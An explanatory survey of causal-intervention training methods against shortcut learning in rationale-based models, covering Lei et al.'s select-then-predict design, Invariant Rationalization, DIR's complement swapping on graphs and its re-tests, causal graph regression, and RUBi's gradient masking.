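# Causal interventions as a training signal against shortcuts in rationale-based models

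## Models that predict from a selected part of the input, and how shortcuts get in

A rationale-based model is a machine-learning model that first selects a small part of its input, or writes a short text of its own, and then makes its prediction from that. The selected part or written text is called the rationale. A person can read it to see what the prediction depends on. However, the rationale often contains a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data without determining it.

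One family of remedies treats shortcut learning as a causal problem. During training, the method alters the suspected shortcut, leaves the supposed cause alone, and penalises the model if its prediction changes. Researchers have tried versions of this on graphs, images, video, text, faces and the written reasoning of language models.

### The select-then-predict design

Researchers have tested these models for a decade on beer reviews, which illustrate the problem well. Users of the website BeerAdvocate describe a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste, and score each one. Suppose a model has to predict the smell score from the text. The right rationale is whatever the reviewer wrote about smell. But beers that smell good usually taste good too, so the sentences about taste also predict the smell score.

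Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design that later work builds on. It joins two neural networks. The selector reads the whole review and marks each word as in or out. The predictor receives only the words marked in, and estimates the score. Nobody tells the selector which words are right; the scores are the only supervision. Training minimises a cost with three terms:

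cost = (predicted score − true score)² + λ₁ · (number of selected words) + λ₂ · (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. The researcher sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

The selector either keeps a word or drops it, and gradients, which a network uses to adjust its parameters, cannot pass through an all-or-nothing choice. Lei and colleagues handled this by sampling selections and estimating the gradient from the resulting losses. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) uses a more recent technique called Gumbel-Softmax, in which the selector gives each word a score between 0 and 1 with some random noise. The model rounds this score to 0 or 1 when it makes a prediction, but ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. It replaces words outside the rationale with vectors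 of zeros, so the prediction can use only the selected words.

That guarantee covers only what the predictor reads. The selector still chooses the words after reading the whole input, so the pattern of its choices can even encode the label, and the selected words may not be the right ones. Dai and Goebel describe the training as a "chicken and egg" problem because the selector needs a good predictor to find out which words matter, and the predictor needs good selections to learn from. If the predictor learns the taste words first, the selector lowers the loss by sending more of them.

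### What the usual objective rewards

Most work in this line states the goal in terms of information. Let X be the review, m a mask of zeros and ones over its words, Z = m ⊙ X the words that the mask keeps, and Y the label. The selector should find

max over m of I(Y; Z), with m inside a length limit.

Here I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty H about Y. Nobody can compute H(Y | Z) directly for real text, so in practice both networks minimise the predictor's cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, instead. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes this substitution before proposing a different objective.

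The formula does not refer to causes. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows why this matters with a small example, a beer review with three yes-or-no features. The smell text influences the label and agrees with it 90% of the time. The overall verdict is an effect of the label, since a reviewer's final judgement partly reflects how the beer smelled, and it also agrees with the label 90% of the time. The palate text has no direct link to the label. It copies the other two features when they agree and follows a coin toss when they differ, so it too matches the label 90% of the time. All three features carry the same amount of information about Y, so the objective does not favour the smell text.

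The problem gets worse if the length limit allows two sentences. When the smell text and the overall verdict are both favourable, the probability of a positive label rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. The objective then ranks the cause plus a correlate above the cause alone.

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder case, which assumes that a hidden factor, the quality of the brand, affects both smell and taste. Suppose good and bad brands are equally common, each kind of text matches the brand's quality 90% of the time, and the smell label matches the smell text 90% of the time. When the taste text is favourable, the smell text is then also favourable in 82% of reviews, and the smell label is positive in 75.6%. With these numbers, the smell text carries about 0.53 bits of information about the label and the taste text about 0.20, so the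 objective favours the smell text, which is the cause of the label. A model that still selects the taste text has failed because its training got stuck. Liu and colleagues argue that such correlations create many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves.

More data may help when training gets stuck, but it cannot break an exact tie. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which deals with rationales that language models write, uses the term "observational equivalence" for two causal structures that generate the same joint distribution and so cannot be told apart by observation alone. The same thing happens inside a single trained model. *What made you do this?* (2018) shows a beer review in which three separate sets of words were each enough on their own for the model's positive aroma prediction.

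Lei and colleagues dealt with the correlations between aspect scores by discarding most of their reviews. Across the roughly 1.5 million reviews, scores for different aspects correlate at 63.5% on average and 79.1% in the worst case. For each aspect, they kept only 80,000 to 90,000 reviews, chosen because the other scores predicted the target score poorly. On that subset, 95.1% of the words their better selector chose for smell came from sentences about smell. When Chang and colleagues trained the same basic design on highly correlated reviews, the figure for aroma was 34.3% with a 20-word rationale. Chang's team also used only 10,000 training reviews and forced the rationale into one unbroken block, so correlation probably does not explain the whole drop.

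### Conditioning, intervening and editing one example

Separating causes from correlates requires a model of how the data arose. *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple structural causal model for graphs that also applies to text. A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for how each one arises from its direct causes and some noise. In this one, the input has two parts, a causal part C and a shortcut S. Only C determines the label Y, so S adds no information about Y once C is known. In the running example, C is the text about smell and S is the text about taste.

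S still predicts Y whenever C and S depend on each other, and there are three ways for that to happen:

- C causes S. A reviewer who loved the smell writes more kindly about the taste.
- S causes C. A reviewer who loved the taste writes more kindly about the smell.
- A common cause E, such as the brand, shapes both.

The differences matter once a method changes S. The proofs of Wu and colleagues exclude the case where S causes C, because changing S then also changes C, and even a perfect predictor may do better under some values of S than under others. The overall verdict in the example from Chang and colleagues does not fit this model, because it is an effect of the label and so still carries information about Y after C is known.

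Conditioning on S and intervening on S are easy to confuse. Conditioning means looking only at the cases where S happens to have a certain value. Intervening, written do(S = s), means setting S to s from outside, which cuts S off from whatever normally influences it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with the barometer on an espresso machine. The reading normally indicates the boiler pressure, but if someone breaks the barometer and forces it to zero, the pressure doesn't change.

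A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular case had S been different. Kaddour and colleagues give the standard method: infer the noise that must have been present in this case, change the variable, and recompute everything downstream with the same noise. For example, intervening on the background of an image yields varied images with the new background, while a counterfactual yields the same image with only its background replaced.

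The answers can differ widely, as the numbers from Liu and colleagues show. In the last two rows, the starting point is a review with favourable text about both smell and taste and a positive smell label, and the label noise is assumed to work by flipping the label in one review out of ten.

| Operation | In the beer example | Smell label |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on S | Keep only reviews with favourable taste text | Positive in 75.6% |
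| do(S = favourable) | Put favourable taste text into every review | Positive in 50% |
| do(C = unfavourable) | Put unfavourable smell text into every review | Positive in 10% |
| Counterfactual change to S | Make the taste text of this one review unfavourable | Stays positive |
| Counterfactual change to C | Make the smell text of this one review unfavourable | Turns negative |

The 50% in the second row is the share of positive labels among all reviews, because setting the taste text gives no information about the smell.

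The table describes the real-world label. A training method applies the same operations to the model's input and observes the prediction instead, which is much easier because it only requires running the model again. Knowing what to change is hard, because real reviews do not come with C and S marked and the method has only the selector's estimate of them. Kaddour and colleagues warn more generally that causal methods depend on assumptions that often cannot be tested with the available data.

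### Two training signals

Interventions provide two training signals. The first is invariance, meaning that the prediction should stay the same when S changes. Kaddour and colleagues give a strict version called counterfactual invariance. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to an attribute if f(x) = f(x′) for every input x and every counterfactual version x′ in which only that attribute and its effects differ. The second signal is sensitivity, meaning that the prediction should change when C changes in a way that changes the label.

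Invariance alone is easy to achieve. A model that predicts "positive" for every beer is invariant to the taste text. The ordinary classification loss rules out that case, but it does not force the model to use all of C, and a method that only penalises changes in the prediction can push the model to ignore too much of the input.

In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, Plyler, Green and Chi (2021) start with a review in which a beer smells great and tastes terrific, labeled positive for smell. They change "great" to "awful", flip the label, and leave the taste phrase alone. When both versions are in the training set, the taste phrase appears once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label. The smell phrase predicts the label as well as before, and the model has to use it to fit both reviews.

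All of this assumes that the method edits the right words. If the selector mistakenly picks the taste phrase when predicting smell, the edit changes that phrase and flips the smell label but leaves the smell phrase as it was. The training signal then rewards the shortcut and makes the true cause look uninformative. This circularity is probably the most serious difficulty for the approach, because the method is meant to repair a selector that makes such mistakes.

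### Invariant Rationalization: given environments, no interventions

Researchers can also detect shortcuts without changing the inputs. Chang and colleagues looked for them by comparing data from different sources, which they call environments. Each environment is a data distribution with its own feature frequencies and its own relation between shortcuts and the label. The relation between cause and label should be the same in all environments.

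Their small example shows why this breaks the tie. Half the beers have favourable smell text in the first environment and 60% do in the second, with no other difference in how the features arise. The smell text still agrees with the label 90% of the time, whether it is favourable or unfavourable. But the probability of a positive label after a favourable overall verdict is now 92.6%, and the probability of a negative label after an unfavourable one is 86.7%. For the palate text, the corresponding figures are 91.2% and 88.3%.

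The method therefore adds a constraint to the usual objective: once the rationale Z is known, the environment E should tell nothing more about the label, or H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z). Three networks enforce it. One predictor sees only the rationale. A second sees the rationale and the name of the environment. The selector minimises

L₁ + λ · h(L₁ − L₂),

where L₁ is the loss of the first predictor, L₂ the loss of the second, and h an increasing function. If knowing the environment helps the second predictor, the rationale must contain something whose meaning varies between environments, and the selector pays for it. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) later applied the same three-network scheme to toxic language.

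To test the method, Chang and colleagues planted a shortcut in IMDB film reviews by adding a comma or a full stop at the start of each sentence. The mark agreed with the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other, but only 10% and 30% of the time in the test data. Lei and colleagues' design included the planted marks in its rationale for 78.24% of the test reviews and reached 72.25% accuracy. Invariant Rationalization never selected them and reached 87.05%. A model that relied on the punctuation alone would have scored about 20%, so the older design must also have used a good deal of real sentiment, as models that pick up shortcuts usually do.

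The result is clean because the environments differed in exactly the feature that the researchers had planted. For the beer reviews, Chang and colleagues had to construct environments. They predicted the target score from the scores for the other aspects, then put the quarter of reviews with the smallest prediction error into one environment and the next quarter into another. This method requires a score for every competing aspect, which amounts to having labels for the shortcuts. They suggest the brand of the beer as a more natural way to define environments. Such information is easy to use when it exists, but it often doesn't.

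Liu and colleagues object that methods based on environments need prior knowledge about the non-causal features and handle only those that somebody thought of in advance. They also cite a theoretical result that it is nearly impossible to divide a data set in a way that reveals every non-causal feature. A feature whose relation to the label is the same in all the environments is mistaken for a cause. Wu and colleagues respond by making their own environments, swapping complements (everything the selector did not choose) between training examples.

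### How researchers measure success

The most common measure is overlap with a known rationale. In about 1,000 beer reviews, people have marked which aspect each sentence discusses. Precision is the share of selected words that fall in sentences about the target aspect, recall is the share of words in those sentences that the selector found, and F1 combines the two. In synthetic data, researchers plant the cause, so they know where it is. Wu and colleagues do this with small graph patterns and report Precision@5, the precision of a model's five top-ranked choices.

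The other measure is accuracy under a changed distribution. Researchers break or reverse the link between shortcut and label in the test data and see how much accuracy the model loses. This detects reliance only on the links they changed, so in the IMDB experiment, a model that relied on some other quirk of film reviews would have lost no accuracy.

A model can predict accurately even when its rationales overlap little with human annotations. In a comparison by Chang and colleagues on beer appearance, with rationales of 20 words, a rival method reached 82.56% accuracy with an overlap F1 of 14.47, while Invariant Rationalization reached 81.30% with an F1 of 53.48. Those accuracies come from validation reviews in which the aspects were less correlated than in training, so even after a deliberate shift in the data, accuracy did not show that the rival method was mostly selecting text from the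 wrong sentences. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme gap on training data. A predictor trained on random selections of 10% of each text reached about 95% accuracy, although a predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments.

Overlap with human marks can also mislead. A human mark shows where a person finds the evidence, but a predictor may respond to something else in the same sentence, such as its length. A selector may also lose recall by picking only one of several adequate phrases, even though one is enough. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked language models to explain their decisions by editing the input in ways that should change those decisions. When the prompt guided the models with rationales, the edits matched human rationales better but were less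 faithful, because they changed the models' own decisions less reliably.

A more direct check is to remove the suspected feature and run the model again. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, did this for MNLI, a data set in which a classifier must judge how two sentences are related, including whether one contradicts the other. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI (odds ratio 2.86), but a given classifier may not use that association. They had a language model remove each suspected feature with a minimal edit that kept the relation between the two sentences, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT relied on nine of ten such features, and RoBERTa, a related classifier, relied on six. On a sentiment task, they found features correlated with the labels but no reliance on any of them, and training against those features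 did not help.

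## DIR: swapping the background of a graph while keeping the label

DIR ("discovering invariant rationales"), the method Wu and colleagues use to make their own environments, combines the rationale of one training example with the part of another that the selector rejected, and keeps the first example's label. The training objective then penalises the model if its loss depends on which rejected part it received.

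Each example is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, for instance, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges, and the task might be to predict whether the molecule inhibits HIV. The selector and the predictor are both graph neural networks, which represent each node by a vector and repeatedly update it from the vectors of the node's neighbours, so that it comes to describe the node's surroundings. Pooling the node vectors, for example by averaging them, gives one vector for the whole graph.

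### The Spurious-Motif benchmark

Wu and colleagues built an artificial data set called Spurious-Motif so that they would know which part of each graph causes its label. Each of the 18,000 graphs consists of a motif attached to a larger base. The motif is a small shape called a cycle, a house or a crane, and it alone determines the label. The base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel.

The three motifs are equally common in the training data. Each motif is attached to one particular base with probability b and to each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. For example, if the house is matched with the tree and b = 0.9, then 90% of houses are attached to trees, 5% to ladders and 5% to wheels. At b = 1/3, which Wu and colleagues call the balanced setting, the base carries no information about the label. The test data always pair motifs and bases at random. At b = 0.9, a model that predicts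 the label from the base alone is therefore right 90% of the time in training and a third of the time in testing.

### How DIR builds and scores its combinations

The selector computes a vector zᵢ for each node i and gives the edge between nodes i and j the score σ(zᵢ · zⱼ), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring fraction r of the edges becomes the rationale, and the rest become the complement. On Spurious-Motif, r is 0.25, or about nine of the 35 edges in an average training graph. A house has only six edges, so even a perfect selector has to include a few edges from the base.

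DIR collects the complements in a memory bank, which in the published algorithm holds those from the current training batch. It combines every complement with every rationale in the batch and gives each combination the label of the graph that the rationale came from. A batch of 32 graphs would give 1,024 combinations.

DIR makes these combinations from class scores instead of building new graphs, so it needs no rule for attaching a house to another graph's ladder. A shared network encodes the rationale and the complement separately, and each has its own classifier. DIR multiplies the rationale's class scores by a sigmoid mask computed from the complement's scores, with a stop-gradient on the mask. After training, it drops the complement's classifier and predicts from the rationale alone.

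Let R(s) be the average loss over the rationales in the batch when each of them is combined with the complement s. The training objective is to minimise

E_s[R(s)] + λ · Var_s[R(s)].

The first term is the mean loss over all complements. The second measures how much the loss varies across complements, and the researcher sets its weight λ. Each complement acts as a separate environment, so nobody has to know the shortcut in advance.

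### What the two terms can detect

Consider a graph with a tree base when b = 0.9. Each motif and each base makes up a third of the training data, so by Bayes' rule

P(House | Tree) = P(Tree | House) · P(House) / P(Tree) = 0.9 · (1/3) / (1/3) = 0.9.

The data follow the product P(C) · P(S | C) · P(Y | C), where C is the motif, S the base and Y the label. Under the general rule given by Kaddour and colleagues, an intervention deletes the factor that normally determines the chosen variable and leaves the other factors unchanged. Setting the base to a tree therefore deletes P(S | C) and leaves P(C) · P(Y | C), so P(House | do(Tree)) equals P(House), or 1/3. Random recombination has the same effect if the selector has split the graphs correctly, because it pairs trees with houses, cycles and cranes equally often.

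The next table gives the cross-entropy loss, using natural logarithms, for four hypothetical models. Each model gives one motif a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, and the models differ only in what they base that choice on. A model that gave each motif a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.10.

| Split | What the prediction follows | Loss before swapping | Mean loss after swapping | Variance after swapping |
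|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The motif | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Right | The base | 0.39 | 2.03 | 0 |
| Right | The motif, except that every tree counts as a house | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Wrong: the base is the rationale | The base | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 |

The second model's loss rises from 0.39 to 2.03, which is worse than guessing, so the mean term detects it easily. The variance term does not detect it at all, because the loss is equally high whether the complement is a tree, a ladder or a wheel.

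In the third model, a single base raises the loss, so the variance rises too. Both terms therefore penalize this model, but Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on this data set, so the variance would add only 0.008 to a mean loss of 0.75.

Neither term detects the mistake in the last row. If the selector picks the base as the rationale, DIR keeps the base with its label and swaps the motifs. The loss is exactly the same after swapping, so the intervention gives no evidence against the base. DIR still pushes the model somewhat toward the motif, since 0.11 is less than 0.39, but ordinary training does the same.

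These models are simplified, since in DIR the complement can affect the prediction only through the mask, but the conclusion still applies. Swapping tests how much the model relies on what the selector left out, so it does not detect a shortcut inside the rationale. However, Wu and colleagues prove that the true cause satisfies their objective, under formal assumptions about how the two parts of the graph arise.

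### Results on Spurious-Motif

Wu and colleagues compared DIR with ordinary training, five graph networks that offer some interpretability or structural information, and three methods designed to withstand changes in the data. They also ran DIR with λ = 0, which removes the variance term but keeps the swapping. The table gives test accuracy in per cent (chance is 33.3) and Precision@5. The baselines for Precision@5 are four networks that use attention or pooling to select part of the graph.

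| Setting | Ordinary training | DIR without variance term | Full DIR | Precision@5, best rival | Precision@5, DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 42.99 | 45.87 | 47.03 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| b = 0.5 | 39.69 | 43.81 | 45.50 | 0.207 | 0.255 |
| b = 0.7 | 38.93 | 42.69 | 43.36 | 0.212 | 0.247 |
| b = 0.9 | 33.61 | 37.12 | 39.87 | 0.148 | 0.192 |

DIR had the highest accuracy and precision in every row. At b = 0.9, ordinary training was at chance, as expected of a model that relies on the base, and DIR was 6.3 points better. The variance term accounts for 2.75 of those points. That is more than expected from the worked example, so either the losses vary much more during real training or part of the 2.75 points is noise. The standard deviation across runs was 1.56 points without the term and 0.56 with it.

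Both scores are low in absolute terms. A Precision@5 of 0.192 means that about one of the five top-ranked choices belonged to the motif, and an accuracy of 39.87% is much closer to guessing than to solving the task.

In the balanced row, where the training data contain no shortcut, DIR still beats ordinary training by 4.0 points. About two thirds of its lead at b = 0.9 may therefore come from something other than resisting the shortcut.

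Even without a shortcut, ordinary training reached only 43%, probably because the test graphs are so much larger. Wu and colleagues deliberately gave them larger bases, so the average graph has 25.4 nodes in training and 88.7 in testing. The selector still keeps a quarter of the edges, which in testing is about 33 of 131. At most six of those can belong to a house, so more than four fifths of the rationale is base even if the selector ranks every edge correctly. The benchmark therefore breaks the shortcut and greatly increases graph size at the same time, and the accuracy figures do not separate the two effects.

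A second caution concerns the validation set, which researchers use to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. For Spurious-Motif, Wu and colleagues used validation graphs without the shortcut. Settings that resist the shortcut score better on such graphs, so the selection procedure used information that the training data lacked. The choice of λ depends on this information, because accuracy falls sharply when λ is too large. The rival methods had the same advantage, so the ranking is probably fair, but someone with only biased data could not repeat the procedure.

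The comparison with the three robust methods is less fair. Invariant risk minimization, for example, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every environment, scored 35.12% at b = 0.9. Wu and colleagues gave these methods random groups of training graphs as environments. Random groups all contain the same shortcut at the same strength, so the methods had little difference between environments to use.

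Wu and colleagues also tracked the variance penalty during training. It rose and then fell almost to zero, and precision improved mostly during the rise. The rationales in the middle of training were already very similar to those at the end. The selector apparently settles on its rationales early, and the rest of training mainly fits the predictor to them. If those early rationales capture the base instead of the motif, later training probably does little to correct them.

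### Three data sets without a planted shortcut

The other three data sets in the original experiments are more realistic, but nobody knows what their shortcuts are, or whether they have any.

- MNIST-75sp turns images of handwritten digits into graphs of up to 75 image patches, and the test graphs have random noise in their features. DIR reached 20.36% accuracy and ordinary training 12.71%, with ten classes. The best rival, a network that receives information about small substructures, reached 19.03%.
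- Graph-SST2 consists of sentences labeled by sentiment, with words as nodes. The test sentences are much shorter than the training sentences. DIR reached 83.29% and ordinary training 81.44%.
- Molhiv is the HIV task. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive molecule above a random negative one. DIR reached 77.05% and ordinary training 76.20%. Without its variance term DIR fell slightly below ordinary training, to 76.05%.

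The gains on sentences and molecules are small. The weight λ also varied widely, from 0.0001 on MNIST-75sp to 100 on Graph-SST2. The rationale kept 60% of the edges on Graph-SST2 and 80% on MNIST-75sp and the molecule dataset, so a chemist would learn little from it.

### Re-tests with other networks and other shifts

Miao, Liu and Li re-tested DIR within months, also in 2022, in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. They used GIN, a different and widely used graph network. DIR scored 45.49% against plain GIN's 39.87% at b = 0.5, but 37.61% against 38.57% at b = 0.9. It also scored below plain GIN on the three realistic data sets. Miao and colleagues tuned DIR extensively and attribute the difference from the original results to the change of network.

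They also measured how often DIR scores a random motif edge higher than a random base edge. This was about 78% of the time at b = 0.5 and b = 0.7, and 49% at b = 0.9, which is no better than chance. This fits the last row of the worked example. DIR finds the motif when the shortcut is moderate, but swapping does not correct the selector when the shortcut is strong enough that the selector picks it instead.

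Miao and colleagues' own method, GSAT, uses no intervention. It gives every edge a probability of being kept, drops edges at random during training, and penalises probabilities that differ from a default such as 0.7. An edge's probability gets close to 1 only if keeping the edge reliably improves the classification. With the network that Wu and colleagues used, GSAT reached 53.11% at b = 0.9, against DIR's published 39.87%, and a Precision@5 of 0.416 against 0.192. PNA, a plain network of another type, beat both methods with 61.40% and no protection against shortcuts, so the choice of network made far more difference here than the intervention did.

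*Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested DIR on newly generated Spurious-Motif graphs and reported a worse result. At b = 0.9, DIR scored 41.90% and ordinary training scored 49.64%, though DIR's standard deviation of 9.39 points makes the size of the gap uncertain. DIR also scored lower than ordinary training on three drug discovery data sets, for example 60.40 against 66.70 when the test molecules differed in size. Chen's team proposed CIGA, which trains the selector to pick similar rationales for graphs with the same label and dissimilar ones for graphs with different labels. CIGA reached 63.41% on the new graphs at b = 0.9, about 25 points below the 88.70% that ordinary training reached when the training and test graphs came from the same mixture.

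DIR's performance also depends on how the test data differ from the training data. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a collection of graph benchmarks, distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the test inputs look different, but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. In a concept shift, a feature that went with one label in training goes with another in testing. When Gui and colleagues split the HIV data by molecule size, DIR did well compared with other methods under concept shift but failed under covariate shift.

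DIR's memory bank contains only complements from the training set, so swapping can break a known association but cannot prepare the model for unfamiliar backgrounds. Wu and colleagues mention this limit and suggest adding plausible backgrounds from outside knowledge. GOOD-Motif, one of the GOOD data sets, tests it directly. *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024) describes one version in which the training graphs have wheels, trees and ladders as bases, the validation graphs have stars, and the test graphs have paths.

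### How later methods changed the recipe

Several later methods still split a graph into two parts but use the complement differently. *Cooperative Classification and Rationalization for Graph Generalization* (2024) describes some of them. DisC and GREA both use the suspected shortcut to create counterfactual training examples. GIL clusters the complements in a batch and treats each cluster as an environment, which makes it more similar to Invariant Rationalization.

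*Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) reverses the selector's task by removing edges that look spurious and keeping the rest. In a case study on GOOD-Motif, this preserved more of the true motif than three methods that try to select the motif directly, although some spurious edges remained. A few leftover base edges may well harm a predictor less than a missing piece of the motif.

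Spurious-Motif is still in use. *TopInG* (2025), which selects subgraphs by their topological structure, reports significant improvements on it over earlier methods. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, call it one of the most challenging benchmarks in the field. They weight the graph's edges by a trained selector's scores and feed the weighted graph back into the same selector. With GSAT on a GIN network at b = 0.9, this improved the rationales, raising edge-ranking quality from 71.97% to 80.49%, but accuracy stayed at about 44%.

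### Causal graph regression

DIR and most of its successors classify graphs. In *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression*, Yin, Qu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to predicting numbers, such as the solubility of a molecule. They object to two features of earlier work.

The first is the assumption that the complement has no predictive power. Molecular weight, for instance, does not cause toxicity but correlates strongly with it. If the training objective treats everything outside the rationale as noise, the selector has a reason to pull all predictive features into the rationale, including the shortcuts. Yin and colleagues therefore train a second output to predict the target from the complement. Their objective, to be minimised, is

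−I(C; Y) + α · I(C; G) − β · I(S; Y),

where C is the rationale, S the complement, G the whole graph and Y the target. The first term rewards a rationale that predicts the target, and the second penalises a rationale that retains too much of the graph. The third rewards a complement that predicts the target. In practice, the first and third terms become squared prediction errors, and the second becomes a penalty on the length of the rationale's vector. The networks for the two parts share their parameters, so the complement's loss also shapes the encoding of the rationale. DIR blocks that route.

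Their second objection is that many earlier methods use class labels to perform or score the swap, and a continuous target does not sort graphs into groups. Yin and colleagues also argue that requiring a recombined graph to keep the original label can force the model to discard everything in the complement. They still add the vector of a randomly chosen complement j to the vector of rationale i, but they score the sum without using the target. Instead they use a contrastive loss, a common technique for learning representations without labels, which trains the sum to resemble the vector of the original graph i more than other graphs in the batch do.

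A drawback of this change is that the contrastive loss tests whether the rationale still identifies its graph, whereas DIR's swap tests whether the rationale still predicts the label. A distinctive background could identify the graph just as well as the true cause could. Only the other part of the objective connects the rationale to the target.

The main test was GOOD-ZINC, a set of molecules where the task is to predict solubility. Its covariate version has about 150,000 training graphs. The table gives the mean absolute error on test molecules that differ from the training molecules, so lower is better. A scaffold is the structural core of a molecule.

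| Change between training and testing | Ordinary training | DIR | GSAT | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, covariate shift | 0.1660 | 0.3650 | 0.1419 | 0.1046 |
| Scaffold, concept shift | 0.1248 | 0.2619 | 0.0999 | 0.0518 |
| Size, covariate shift | 0.2331 | 0.4224 | 0.2112 | 0.1484 |
| Size, concept shift | 0.1406 | 0.3630 | 0.1043 | 0.0580 |

The new method had the lowest error throughout, and DIR's error was about twice that of ordinary training or more. DIR also did badly on molecules like those in training, with an error of 0.2483 against 0.1188 in the first setting, so its problem here was not limited to new molecules.

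On three smaller data sets of chemical reactions, the new method had the lowest error under changed conditions in six of ten comparisons, often by a small margin. DIR had higher error than ordinary training in all ten. Yin and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. Removing the contrastive swap generally hurt performance more than removing the terms for the rationale and complement, though the reverse was true on one of the reaction data sets.

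These comparisons may understate how well DIR can perform. Yin and colleagues used consistent architectures and hyperparameters for all methods, whereas Wu and colleagues needed values of λ that differed by a factor of a million between data sets. Still, a method that depends so heavily on tuning is hard to use without shortcut-free validation data.

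## RUBi and DIR: stopping gradients from the shortcut branch

DIR's sigmoid mask comes from RUBi, an earlier training method for visual question answering, the task of answering a written question about an image. Models for this task often ignore the image. If most bananas in the training images are yellow, a model can learn to answer "yellow" whenever the question contains "what color" and "bananas". *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model given only the question answers about 44% of questions correctly on VQA v2, a popular data set of photographs and questions.

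RUBi treats whatever can be inferred about the answer from the question alone as the shortcut. It captures this with a shortcut branch, an auxiliary classifier that receives the question but not the image and is used only during training. RUBi has no selector and produces no rationale.

### What the mask does to the loss

The main model gives each possible answer k a score z_k, and the branch gives it a number u_k. RUBi combines them before computing the cross-entropy loss:

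masked score of answer k = z_k · σ(u_k)

The sigmoid σ turns u_k into a mask value between 0 and 1, so the mask shrinks the scores of some answers more than others.

In the example from Cadene and colleagues, the mask for a question about a banana's colour is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for "green" and "white". If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The mask is meant to make the model learn less from yellow bananas and more from green ones.

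The loss alone does not determine how much the model learns. Training adjusts each score according to its gradient, which is

mask_k · (p_k − 1[k = y]).

Here p_k is the probability of answer k after masking, y is the right answer, and 1[k = y] is 1 when k = y and 0 otherwise. A negative gradient means training raises the score. The table shows a case with three possible answers, scored 2, 1 and 1, where the first answer is right.

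| Mask | Probability of the right answer | Loss | Gradients on the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.42, 0.21, 0.21 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 (the branch favours the right answer) | 0.69 | 0.37 | −0.28, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 (the branch favours a wrong answer) | 0.32 | 1.13 | −0.20, 0.39, 0.07 |

The loss is three times as high in the last row as in the row above, but the gradient vector is only 1.6 times as long (0.45 against 0.29). Both gradients are shorter than without a mask (0.52), because the mask scales down the gradients as well as the scores. The part of the gradient that raises the right answer's score is weakest in the last row. Most of that row's gradient lowers the score of the answer that the branch favours, so training on a green banana mainly teaches the model not to say "yellow".

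The mask also behaves differently when scores are negative. Subtracting 3 from every score gives −1, −2 and −2, which leaves the prediction of an ordinary softmax unchanged. But the mask that favours the right answer then gives a loss of 1.31, and the mask that favours a wrong answer gives 0.67. Multiplying a negative number by 0.3 brings it closer to zero than multiplying it by 0.9 does, so a low mask value helps an answer with a negative score. The product therefore works as intended only when the scores are mostly positive.

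### Where each gradient goes

Training passes gradients backward from a loss through every module that contributed to it. A stop-gradient, which programmers call "detach", blocks them at a chosen value. That value is still used to compute the loss, but no gradient passes back through it to the modules that produced it.

RUBi (Cadene and colleagues) and DIR (Wu and colleagues) each have two losses. The main loss scores the masked prediction, and the shortcut loss scores the shortcut branch's own prediction. In both methods, the branch and the main model share an encoder, the network that turns the question or subgraph into vectors. The methods differ in where they stop gradients.

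| Gradient path | RUBi | DIR |
|---|---|---|
| Main loss to the shared encoder, through the main prediction | Open | Open |
| Main loss to the shortcut branch, through the mask | Open | Blocked |
| Main loss to the shared encoder, through the mask | Open | Blocked |
| Shortcut loss to the shortcut branch | Open | Open |
| Shortcut loss to the shared encoder | Blocked | Blocked |
| Shortcut loss to the selector | No selector | Blocked |

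Both methods stop the gradient of the shortcut loss before it reaches the shared encoder. Otherwise, the encoder would learn features that predict the label from the shortcut, and the main model could use them. RUBi only partly prevents this. A mask that predicts the answer from the question also lowers the main loss, and the gradient of the main loss reaches the question encoder through the mask. The main loss can therefore still train the encoder to pick up question-only cues.

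DIR also has to stop the shortcut loss's gradients before they reach the selector. The shortcut loss is low when the complement predicts the label well, and the easiest way for the selector to lower it would be to put the motif in the complement. That would work directly against the main loss, which trains the selector to put the motif in the rationale.

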